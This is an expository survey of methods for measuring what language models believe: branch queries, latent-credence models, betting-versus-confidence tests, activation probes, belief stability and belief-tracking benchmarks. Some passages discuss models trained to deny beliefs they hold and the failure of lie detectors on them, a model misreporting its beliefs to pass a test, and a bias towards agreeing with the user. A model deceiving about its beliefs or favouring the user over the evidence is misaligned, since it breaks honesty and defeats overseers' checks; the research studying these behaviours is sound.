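A branch query puts the question to a copy of the conversation, which is then deleted, so asking it doesn't affect the original conversation. Samanta and colleagues use branch queries when a simulated user recounts a personal conflict in instalments, checking after each one whether the model thinks the user is in the wrong. In their film-rating task, they instead insert the model's latest guess about the user's tastes into the conversation as its reply, so each measurement can influence the next.

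A branch query leaves the original conversation unchanged, but its wording can still influence the answer. The question may also prompt the copy to do reasoning that the original never does, and so partly create the belief it was meant to measure.

Another option is a fresh prompt, which lists the evidence so far in a new conversation. This shows what the model concludes from the evidence, while a branch query shows what one instance accepts after the whole conversation, including its own replies. The two can differ even when those replies add no information. Samanta and colleagues showed the small model Qwen 2.5 3B a hundred coin flips, with "Noted." as its only reply between messages. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten flips per message and 0.18 with all hundred in one message. Larger models were less sensitive to the format.

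### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

If different methods give different numbers, they may not measure the same thing. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this by checking whether a single number per case could predict a model's answers to many different questions.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to the werewolves' team, and judges whether a particular player is on that team. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

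For every case, each of nine models gave 16 answers in separate prompts, since questions asked together can influence one another. Three of the answers were reports: a probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four thresholds in three ways:

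| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet: gain if true, against a loss of 1 | Equivalent cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a hidden credence $z$ lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The stated probability varies randomly around $z$. For decision $j$, the probability of acting is

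$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit} z, \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where the logit is the log-odds, as in Murphy's forecasting formula. A higher $z$ always makes the action more likely. The constant $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model acts in response to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ how sharply it responds to $z$. This restriction is essential, because with no limits on the formula a single number could encode any pattern of answers at all.

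They estimated these constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the strongest models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower. Adding a second hidden variable or using more flexible curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

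For the most capable models, the method also worked on prompts it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder could estimate the constants from two of the three presentations and still predict decisions in the third, and they could do the same across the three domains. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably.

The stated probability contained most of the useful information. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from that one number with predictions from all the other answers, counting only the concordance above 0.5. If the stated probability gave 0.87 and the full set gave 0.90, for example, it would recover $0.37/0.40$, or about 93%. For the best models, it recovered over 90%, so branch queries to those models can get most of the information by asking one question instead of sixteen.

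A model can have high concordance even if its answers to a single case disagree with one another. A model that always acted as if its credence were half the number it stated could still put every pair of cases in the right order. Smolin and Wilder therefore also calculated the value of $z$ at which a model was as likely to act as not, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, came closest to the instructed thresholds. The thresholds of the other two, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, depended on the presentation. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another form. Risk aversion could explain this, so Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that guide their choices but don't correspond neatly to probabilities.

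All of this concerns one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no unknown. The credence is also partly specific to the instance, since answers that shared the same sampled reasoning were more alike than answers that didn't.

### Whether stated beliefs account for actions

Yamin, Wilder and colleagues published a stricter test in February 2026. It assumes nothing about a model's preferences except that they depend on the action and the true outcome. If a stated probability is the belief behind a model's choices, it should reflect everything the model has inferred about the outcome.

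A model might give a hundred patients the same 0.30 chance of heart disease. If half of the patients it then diagnoses with the disease turn out to have it, compared with a fifth of the rest, its diagnoses must have used information that the 0.30 left out. The first part of the test checks for such information. The second checks that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

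The researchers used four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children), with 200 cases each and five repetitions. Models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate context windows because, in experiments on people, stating a belief can change what someone does next.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first part, but the amount of leftover information varied widely. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the leftover information. On the second part, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one clearly failed.

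Passing would not have proved that the stated beliefs were genuine. A model that chose its probabilities and actions at random would pass the first part, and a capable model that misreported its beliefs on purpose could pass both.

### Bets that contradict stated confidence

Pal and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked seven models for their credences on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and separately showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet up to $100. No model bet on the side its credence favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not. Six of the seven always chose the right side when betting on a fair coin at the wrong price, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem.

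They found a weaker mismatch when models could look up the answer to a trivia question. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some the relationship was close to zero. When the researchers challenged the models' answers, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for standing by the answers it was more confident in, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Better calibration only weakly predicted better consistency. Stated probabilities had a much lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.13 against 0.43) but matched the models' actions less well.

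Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are partly right. The elicitation methods may miss the belief that drives the action, or the models may have no fixed confidence to elicit.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from which models were tested. Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which Smolin and Wilder tested. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, more capable models were more coherent on the same tasks, so newer models would probably do better on Pal and colleagues' tests too. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because the small Gemma 2 9B scored 0.76 in the challenge experiment, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

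The tasks matter at least as much. Pal and colleagues' betting prompt includes the market's probability, while their confidence prompt doesn't. A model with a credence of 0.60 might sensibly move to 0.50 after seeing a market price of 0.45. It should then bet less, but still on yes, so deference to the market explains small bets better than bets in the opposite direction. Each model bet the same way under two different payoff rules about 90% of the time, which suggests that the betting prompt produced a fairly stable estimate, different from the one produced by the confidence prompt.

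Whether the model could reason before answering also varied. On the forecasting questions, Pal and colleagues required a single-letter answer when they measured confidence from token probabilities, but they let the model reason before betting. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before all 16 answers. Okcu and colleagues found that reasoning brought a model's moves closer to the beliefs they estimated with activation probes, which are small classifiers applied to a network's internal activity.

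The studies also count different things as failures. Smolin and Wilder's main test fits a separate constant to each prompt, so a model that always demands generous odds still counts as predictable. Pal and colleagues would count its overcautious bets as errors. Neither team ran the other's test, so we can't tell exactly how much each difference contributes.

Some newer models still fail to act on what they report. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) penalised wrong answers and let models decline to answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored −0.063 on average, but would have scored 0.007 if it had followed the best rule for using its stated confidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less in games than they would have by playing the best response to their stated beliefs. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, with the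 whole grid in view, correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

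## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

The methods described so far rely on what a model writes or on its next-token probabilities, so they can fail if the model has learned to give answers that contradict its beliefs. Researchers with access to the network can also examine the calculations that lead to an answer. A token's activation is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that the network holds for that token after a given layer. If the network computes whether a statement is true while producing its reply, the activations may contain the result.

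An activation probe takes an activation and returns a number from 0 to 1, which researchers interpret as the probability that the statement is true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation $a$ by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot a + b)}}$$

The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe works, activations for true statements lie further along this "truth direction" than activations for false ones.

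### Probes trained on labelled statements

Researchers usually train a probe by showing the model thousands of statements that people have labelled true or false. For each statement, a program records the activation at the last word, which has received information from all the words before it. The probe takes only these activations as input, not the text of the statements, and the program adjusts it until its outputs match the labels.

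In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe of this kind for LLaMA 30B, following Azaria and Mitchell's design. After training on topics such as animals, cities and companies, the probe correctly classified 83% of statements about scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 41%, which is worse than guessing. Training it on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised this to 53%. The probe had evidently learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in statements containing the word "not".

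More varied training data would probably fix the problem with negation. But testers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected either of those properties would also score well.

An accurate probe may not measure the model's credences, because it is trained to match the labels. Suppose a model got every statement about chemical elements backwards. A probe could learn to reverse the model's answers, and its output would then match the truth about the elements rather than what the model believes.

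### Contrast-Consistent Search

In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer yes ($x^+$) and once with the answer no ($x^-$). They subtracted the average activation of all the yes versions from each yes version, and did the same for the no versions, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word was there. They then trained a linear probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

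$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises indecision and is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. The outputs can't serve as credences, because training pushes them towards 0 or 1 however unsure the model is.

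Across five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever labelling scored higher. The most promising result came from the UnifiedQA model. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new one, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The probe seemed to have found what the model accepted, even when the model answered differently.

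Levinstein and Herrmann could not reproduce this success on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations. Their probes achieved low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. The last-layer probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, so it had learned to detect negation despite the subtraction step.

A better subtraction step might hide the negation, but the probe could then pick up another feature that isn't truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise points out that the probe could pick up whichever feature is next most prominent. For example, whether most people believe a statement would also meet the coherence requirement, because when most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation. A method that relies only on coherence therefore can't single out truth.

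### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Since neither accuracy nor coherence was enough, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A pattern of internal activity can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat the pattern as a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | A test |
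|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Compare the readings with settled facts |
| Coherence | The readings fit together across logical combinations and rewordings | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works across subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on medicines |
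| Use | The model relies on the pattern when it produces text | Change the pattern from "true" to "false" and see whether the answers get worse |

The probe that failed on negations had some accuracy but little coherence. The evidence on uniformity was also discouraging because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

Use is the hardest standard to test, because nobody fully knows how a model gets from what it accepts as true to what it writes. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would write very different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing simple cases. For example, a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain should do so less reliably after researchers edit its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false".

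They left open whether beliefs should also be stable over time, partly because probing methods in 2024 were too immature to test it.

### How well a belief holds up beside others

Two beliefs can have the same credence but differ in how easily other information would dislodge them. A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If it hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures this difference in twelve models, using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings.

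They used a probe developed by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. It returns the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" for a statement. Its training examples for "neither" are statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model ought to suspend judgement. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable of the three. Each model's threshold, $t$, is the lowest probability of "true" among its beliefs.

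To estimate the credence in a belief $P$ in light of another statement $x$, the researchers gave the model the sentence "Given $x$, $P$." and applied a second probe to the resulting activations. They had trained this probe on similar sentences, labelled by a fixed rule. If $x$ is true or neither, the sentence gets the same label as $P$, and if $x$ is false, it gets the label "neither". Let $c(P \mid x)$ be the second probe's probability of "true", and let $X$ be the set of statements that the model does not reject. The stability of $P$ is the share of the other statements in $X$ that leave it above the threshold:

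$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ (other than } P\text{) with } c(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements in } X \text{ other than } P}$$

If $X$ contains 1,000 other statements and $P$ stays above the threshold with 880 of them, its stability is 0.88. Average stability was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical treatments, and 0.74 for word meanings.

Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for $P$, $x$ and "Given $x$, $P$" could all come from one distribution. At most 0.21% of pairs passed this test exactly in any model and subject, but the violations were mostly small. To become coherent, the nine probabilities in the median pair would have to move by an average of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for word meanings. Even changes this small could move a probability across the threshold, so the stability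 scores may be wrong.

The quantity $c(P \mid x)$ differs from an ordinary conditional credence because the labelling rule counts "Given $x$, $P$" as true only when $P$ is true and $x$ is not false. Under this rule, coherent probabilities would never allow a rise like the one in the repair problem, where the zero-current reading raised the credence in a dead battery from 0.45 to 0.60. Dies and colleagues also tried a second estimate that corrects for this. It ranked beliefs similarly but gave much higher scores, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores. The labelling rule also ignores whether $x$ has any bearing on $P$, so a low score may partly reflect how much an extra sentence disturbs the probe.

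The measure seems to add information beyond the credence itself, which typically explained only 39% to 47% of the differences in stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile for their credence across different models, although the correlations were modest. To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs with similar credences and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was statistically clear in only 11 of them, and clearly went the other way in one. For now, the score is better suited to comparing groups of beliefs than to predicting whether a particular belief will hold. High stability is not always desirable, since a false belief that withstands all counterevidence would be very stable.

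### Distributions over the source of a text

Another line of research looks for a whole probability distribution in the activations, rather than a verdict on one statement. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from a source that moves between hidden states and writes a token at each step. One of their examples writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who knows this rule but joins partway through still has to work out where the source is in its cycle:

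| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row follows from Bayes' rule, combined with the source's move to its next state. If $\eta$ is the current distribution and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ writes $x$ and moves to state $j$, the new distribution is

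$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Three rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit but differ about later ones, so a good predictor has to keep them apart.

A network encodes such a distribution if a single linear formula recovers the probabilities from its activations, whatever the text so far. Shai and colleagues found such formulas for small networks trained on artificial sources. For one source with three hidden states, the correct distributions form a fractal when plotted, and the same fractal appeared in the network's activations. For another source, distances between activations closely matched distances between the correct distributions ($R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.95). They matched distances between next-token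 predictions much less well (0.31). The networks had therefore kept information needed only for later predictions. But these sources had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the study did not test whether the networks used the distributions.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to six ready-made language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model with long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources, most of them newly designed. After about 15,000 letters, linear probes could recover the distribution over hidden states, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and source. The researchers also edited the part of the activity that the probes had identified. Replacing it with an unrelated distribution made the models' predictions much worse,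 while targeted edits left them about as good as before. This is direct evidence that the models use the information the probes recover, and most truth probes lack such evidence.

The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden setting with eight values influenced its word choices. A small network trained on this text encoded the distribution over the eight values with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A network trained on text in which the setting changed in a different pattern reached 0.41, so training on the right pattern added little. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, for similar structures and found 13 candidates. Only a few passed a test of whether they carried predictive information, and the paper calls its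 evidence preliminary.

Shai and colleagues call the encoded distribution a belief state, but it is a distribution over states of whatever produces the text, which needn't be a belief about the world. Suppose a model reads a forum post by someone who thinks the earth is flat. To predict the next sentence, the model should become nearly certain that the writer is a flat-earther, but it needn't give any credence to the earth being flat. The two kinds of distribution overlap when the text depends on the facts. For example, predicting a careful technician's notes on a circuit repair requires some estimate of which component failed. Even then, finding the distribution doesn't show which parts of it concern the circuit and which concern the technician.

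### Truth directions in a long conversation

A probe that works on isolated statements may stop working in the middle of a conversation, which is where it would be most useful for tracking beliefs. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a probe on the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then scored how much more factual the probe rated the true answer than the false one. A negative score meant the probe rated the false answer as more factual.

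Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving a few examples was enough to make the scores negative. The probe might have been tracking which answer the situation called for, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data until it could handle them. They then replayed two scripted conversations as if the model had taken part. In one, the topic is whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, while the scores for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The chakra result is more informative because the consciousness questions have no agreed answers.

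The same thing happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each speaker. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Smaller versions of Gemma changed less, and the smallest hardly at all. Contrast-Consistent Search did worse than the trained probe. It was usually below chance on the conversation's topic and sometimes failed on general questions too.

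Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. But on the revealed-belief definition, an instance that now answers differently accepts something different, so the probe's output may be correct. Alternatively, the direction may no longer represent truth in that context. The probe's output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The study covered only a few conversations, but they show that a probe that is accurate on isolated questions may not be accurate later in a conversation.

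### Detecting lies and translating activity into text

Probes would be most useful on models that hide what they believe, but they have done badly on such models. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they denied in their answers, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Two activation probes and a detector based on token probabilities worked fairly well on models that were only told to lie, and better on more capable ones, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached 0.82, where guessing would give 0.50, but it had an advantage because Cooney selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

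A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended method, which trains the company's model Claude to translate activations into readable text. An autoencoder compresses its input into a form from which it can reconstruct the input, and here that form is ordinary language. Researchers can therefore find things in the activity that they hadn't thought to look for. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

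However, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the translations can contain false claims and that they vary with the layer examined. It therefore recommends confirming any recurring theme by other means.

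## Checking each update against the correct answer

However researchers read out a model's belief state, they need the correct one to compare it with to check each update. In a closed puzzle, a program can provide the correct state after every turn.

A model can go wrong in the middle of a conversation and recover by the end, so testers who save effort by marking only the final answer can miss the error. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, gave four small open models a series of reports from robots and sensors about whether a piece of equipment was behaving normally. Accuracy rose and fell along the series, with large failures partway through that a final score would not have shown.

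### Staying, updating and ignoring noise

BeliefTrack, the source of the repair problem, contains a second puzzle called rule discovery, which Xu and colleagues adapted from an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The model receives a list of candidate rules about triples of numbers. At each turn, a host shows a triple and says whether it obeys a hidden rule, and the model lists every candidate that still fits all the evidence.

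Let $S^*_t$ be the correct set of hypotheses after turn $t$ and $\hat{S}_t$ the set the model gives. The model is right only if the two are identical. BeliefTrack distinguishes three failures:

- **Failed stay:** the new evidence leaves the correct set unchanged ($S^*_t = S^*_{t-1}$), but the model gives a different set.
- **Failed update:** the correct set changes ($S^*_t \neq S^*_{t-1}$), but the model doesn't arrive at the new one. In the test cases, the change always comes from a correction to earlier evidence.
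- **Failed isolation:** the model is right when it sees only the evidence, but wrong when the same evidence comes with irrelevant remarks.

In one episode there were ten candidate rules, and the host added a misleading remark at every turn:

| Turn | Triple | Obeys the rule? | Remark | Correct set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, 3, 5 | yes | favours a rule that this triple excludes | ascending order; sum divisible by 3 |
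| 2 | −6, 6, 8 | yes | repeats the first remark | ascending order |
| 3 | −7, −10, 8 | no | favours another excluded rule | ascending order |
| 4 | 2, 2, −7 | no | "ascending order" looks unlikely | ascending order |
| 5 | −3, −4, −7 | no | "ascending order" is probably wrong | ascending order |

The first triple excludes eight of the ten rules. For example, it excludes "the product is positive" because its product is −75. The second triple adds up to 8, which excludes "sum divisible by 3" and leaves only "ascending order". The last three triples are not in ascending order and the host says no to each, which is consistent with that rule, so the correct set stays the same. The model gave the correct set for the first four turns. At turn five it mentioned the host's remark, began to recheck the evidence, stopped partway and returned an empty set.

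One could test updating by changing the episode so that the host corrects the second verdict to "no" straight after turn two. That correction would exclude "ascending order" and make "sum divisible by 3" fit again, so the model would have to restore a rule it had already rejected. As with the faulty meter reading in the repair problem, the model would have to start again without the withdrawn evidence.

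Xu and colleagues run every case three times and count it as failed if any run fails, which can make their percentages higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation. If all cases were equally hard, a reported rate of 47% would mean a 19% chance of failure per run, because $1 - 0.81^3 \approx 0.47$. If some cases always failed and the rest never did, the chance per run would be 47%. The true chance lies between 19% and 47%.

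In a pilot test on 135 rule-discovery cases with misleading remarks, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 20.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus 46.7%. The main experiments used two smaller open models, whose weights the researchers could train. These are the failure rates of the newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, on rule discovery:

| | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
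| With belief-tracking instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| After training on rule discovery | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| After training on circuit diagnosis | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

The instructions in the second row give the model the whole procedure, which is to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore opinions and background, check every candidate against the list, and reconsider rejected candidates after a correction. They made updating worse and had little effect on the rest. The apparent improvement on isolation is a single case out of 43. The instructions helped the older Qwen2.5-7B more, mainly on the staying test in circuit diagnosis, but it still failed most of the other tests.

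The untrained models also did worse in longer conversations. Failed stays became more common as redundant evidence accumulated, and failed updates became more common when more turns separated a mistaken reading from its correction. Among the irrelevant remarks, confident assertions hurt performance more than praise or time pressure did.

### Training a model to track hypotheses

The training in the last two rows is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. Xu and colleagues scored each answer by its overlap with the correct set:

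$$R = \frac{|\hat{S}_t \cap S^*_t|}{|\hat{S}_t \cup S^*_t|}$$

The numerator counts the hypotheses that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts those that appear in at least one. If only "ascending order" is correct, a model that also lists "sum divisible by 3" scores 1/2, while one that lists nothing scores 0. A reward for exact matches would give both answers 0, so the model would learn nothing from getting closer. Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate, averaged over both puzzles and all three kinds of failure, was 65.3% before training, 31.1% after training on rule discovery with the exact-match reward, and 18.1% after the same training with the overlap reward.

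The training rules were different from the test rules, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Training on rule discovery also helped with circuits, where failed stays fell from 43.2% to 20.0% and failed updates from 62.7% to 21.4%. Failed isolation fell sharply in both puzzles, even though no training case contained an irrelevant remark. The model seems to have learned something fairly general, perhaps just the habit of checking each candidate against all the evidence. Its scores on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, though its mathematics score was already 94%, which left little room for improvement.

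To examine the untrained model's errors, Xu and colleagues used a kind of branch query. They cut the conversation at a given turn, asked the model to rank all the candidate hypotheses, and tracked the rank of one that belonged in the correct set. In failed stays, that hypothesis slipped down the ranking although nothing had changed. When a correction restored a hypothesis to the correct set, the model often still ranked it near the bottom. Sometimes the model ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it out of its answer, so its ranking and its answer indicated different beliefs.

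They also tried to reproduce the effect of training without changing any weights. They collected cases that the untrained model got wrong and the trained model got right, and recorded both networks' activations at the last token before the answer. The average difference between the two gives a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the untrained network's activation $h$ at the same point:

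$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

On rule discovery, this cut failed stays by 78.6%, failed updates by 92.3% and failed isolation by 48.8%. These figures overstate the method's effect, because the researchers chose the best-performing layer and strength $\alpha$ on the same cases they scored. With the same settings and no further tuning, the reductions on circuits were 20.7%, 23.5% and 12.8%. The circuits result is better evidence, and it suggests that part of what training adds is a shift the untrained network can already use.

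### How far a credence should move

A set of hypotheses shows which possibilities a model has ruled out, but not whether it has moved its credences by the right amount. The simplest test of that uses a coin whose chance of landing heads, $\theta$, is unknown. Suppose every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After three heads and one tail, the probability of each value is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, and the correct credence in heads on the next flip is the average of $\theta$:

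$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.667$$

The same calculation for any sequence gives

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{1 + \text{heads}}{2 + \text{flips}}$$

An answer of 0.75 would be too high after only four flips. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the formula gives 0.745, so the starting assumption hardly matters.

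In BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models sequences of 100 flips from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The models, from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, have 3 to 70 billion parameters. All of them generally moved their probabilities in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger ones separated the three coins more clearly but often overshot, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 when the formula gave more moderate values.

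Forgetting can't explain these errors, because every question included the running totals of heads and tails. The wording of the question might explain some of them. The researchers prompted the model to predict the next flip and answer only A or B, then took the probability of the letter for heads as its credence. Someone who is sure that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should say heads every time if they have to name one side. A model that did the same would give the letter for heads a probability near 1, which the benchmark would record as an overreaction. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the results can depend on how they phrase the question.

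### Good guesses about causes, poor predictions

Many useful beliefs are about hidden causes, which matter because they help us predict other things. BayesBench uses film ratings to test both inferring a hidden cause and making predictions from it. The researchers sorted the users of a film site into four types by taste, and replaced film titles and genres with neutral labels so that a model couldn't rely on what it knew about films. The model saw 50 ratings by one user, estimated the user's type, and predicted the user's rating of another film.

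Bayes' rule gives the correct distribution at both steps. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the model's distribution $q$ was from the correct one, $p$, by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The larger models were better at working out the user's type but worse at predicting how that user would rate the film. For user types, the average distance was 0.61 in both 3-billion-parameter models and fell to 0.45 in Llama 70B and 0.47 in Qwen 32B. For predicted ratings, the average distance rose between the smallest and largest models, from 0.28 to 0.53 for Llama and from 0.37 to 0.66 for Qwen.

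Samanta and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use what they infer. Some direct evidence for this is that several models made better predictions when told which type they had found most likely, although the gains were modest and uneven.

I suspect that decisiveness accounts for much of the rest, as it may in the coin task.

After 50 ratings, the correct distribution over types is concentrated on one type, so a model that puts all its probability on that type is still close to correct. But the correct distribution over ratings stays spread out however much evidence there is. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. A model that puts all its probability on four stars has picked the most likely rating, but its distance from the correct distribution is 0.60, while a model that gives each rating 0.20 has a distance of 0.25.

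The comparison is also unfair in that the model had less information than the Bayesian calculation. The prompt gave the model each type's average rating for the 50 films in the sequence, but left out the film it had to predict so that it couldn't look up the answer. The Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings for every film, including that one. Some of the distance therefore reflects missing information that better updating could not replace.

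### Taking part in the conversation

In the tasks above, the model mostly takes in prepared evidence. An assistant usually also talks to the person supplying the evidence, and BayesBench tests whether doing so changes the model's conclusions. The test uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In the passive version, the model receives the facts in instalments, with neutral acknowledgements between them. In the active version, another model plays the writer, and the tested model replies as an adviser.

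Active conversation made the models less likely to judge the writer at fault, especially early on, before much of the relevant evidence had arrived. The larger models largely corrected this by the end, while the smaller ones tended to keep favoring the writer. Final answers became less accurate when the writer was at fault and more accurate when the writer wasn't. Only Qwen 14B and Qwen 32B became clearly less accurate overall when the two kinds of case were weighted equally. The effect is therefore mostly a bias towards the user, and the models lost little of their ability to tell the cases apart.

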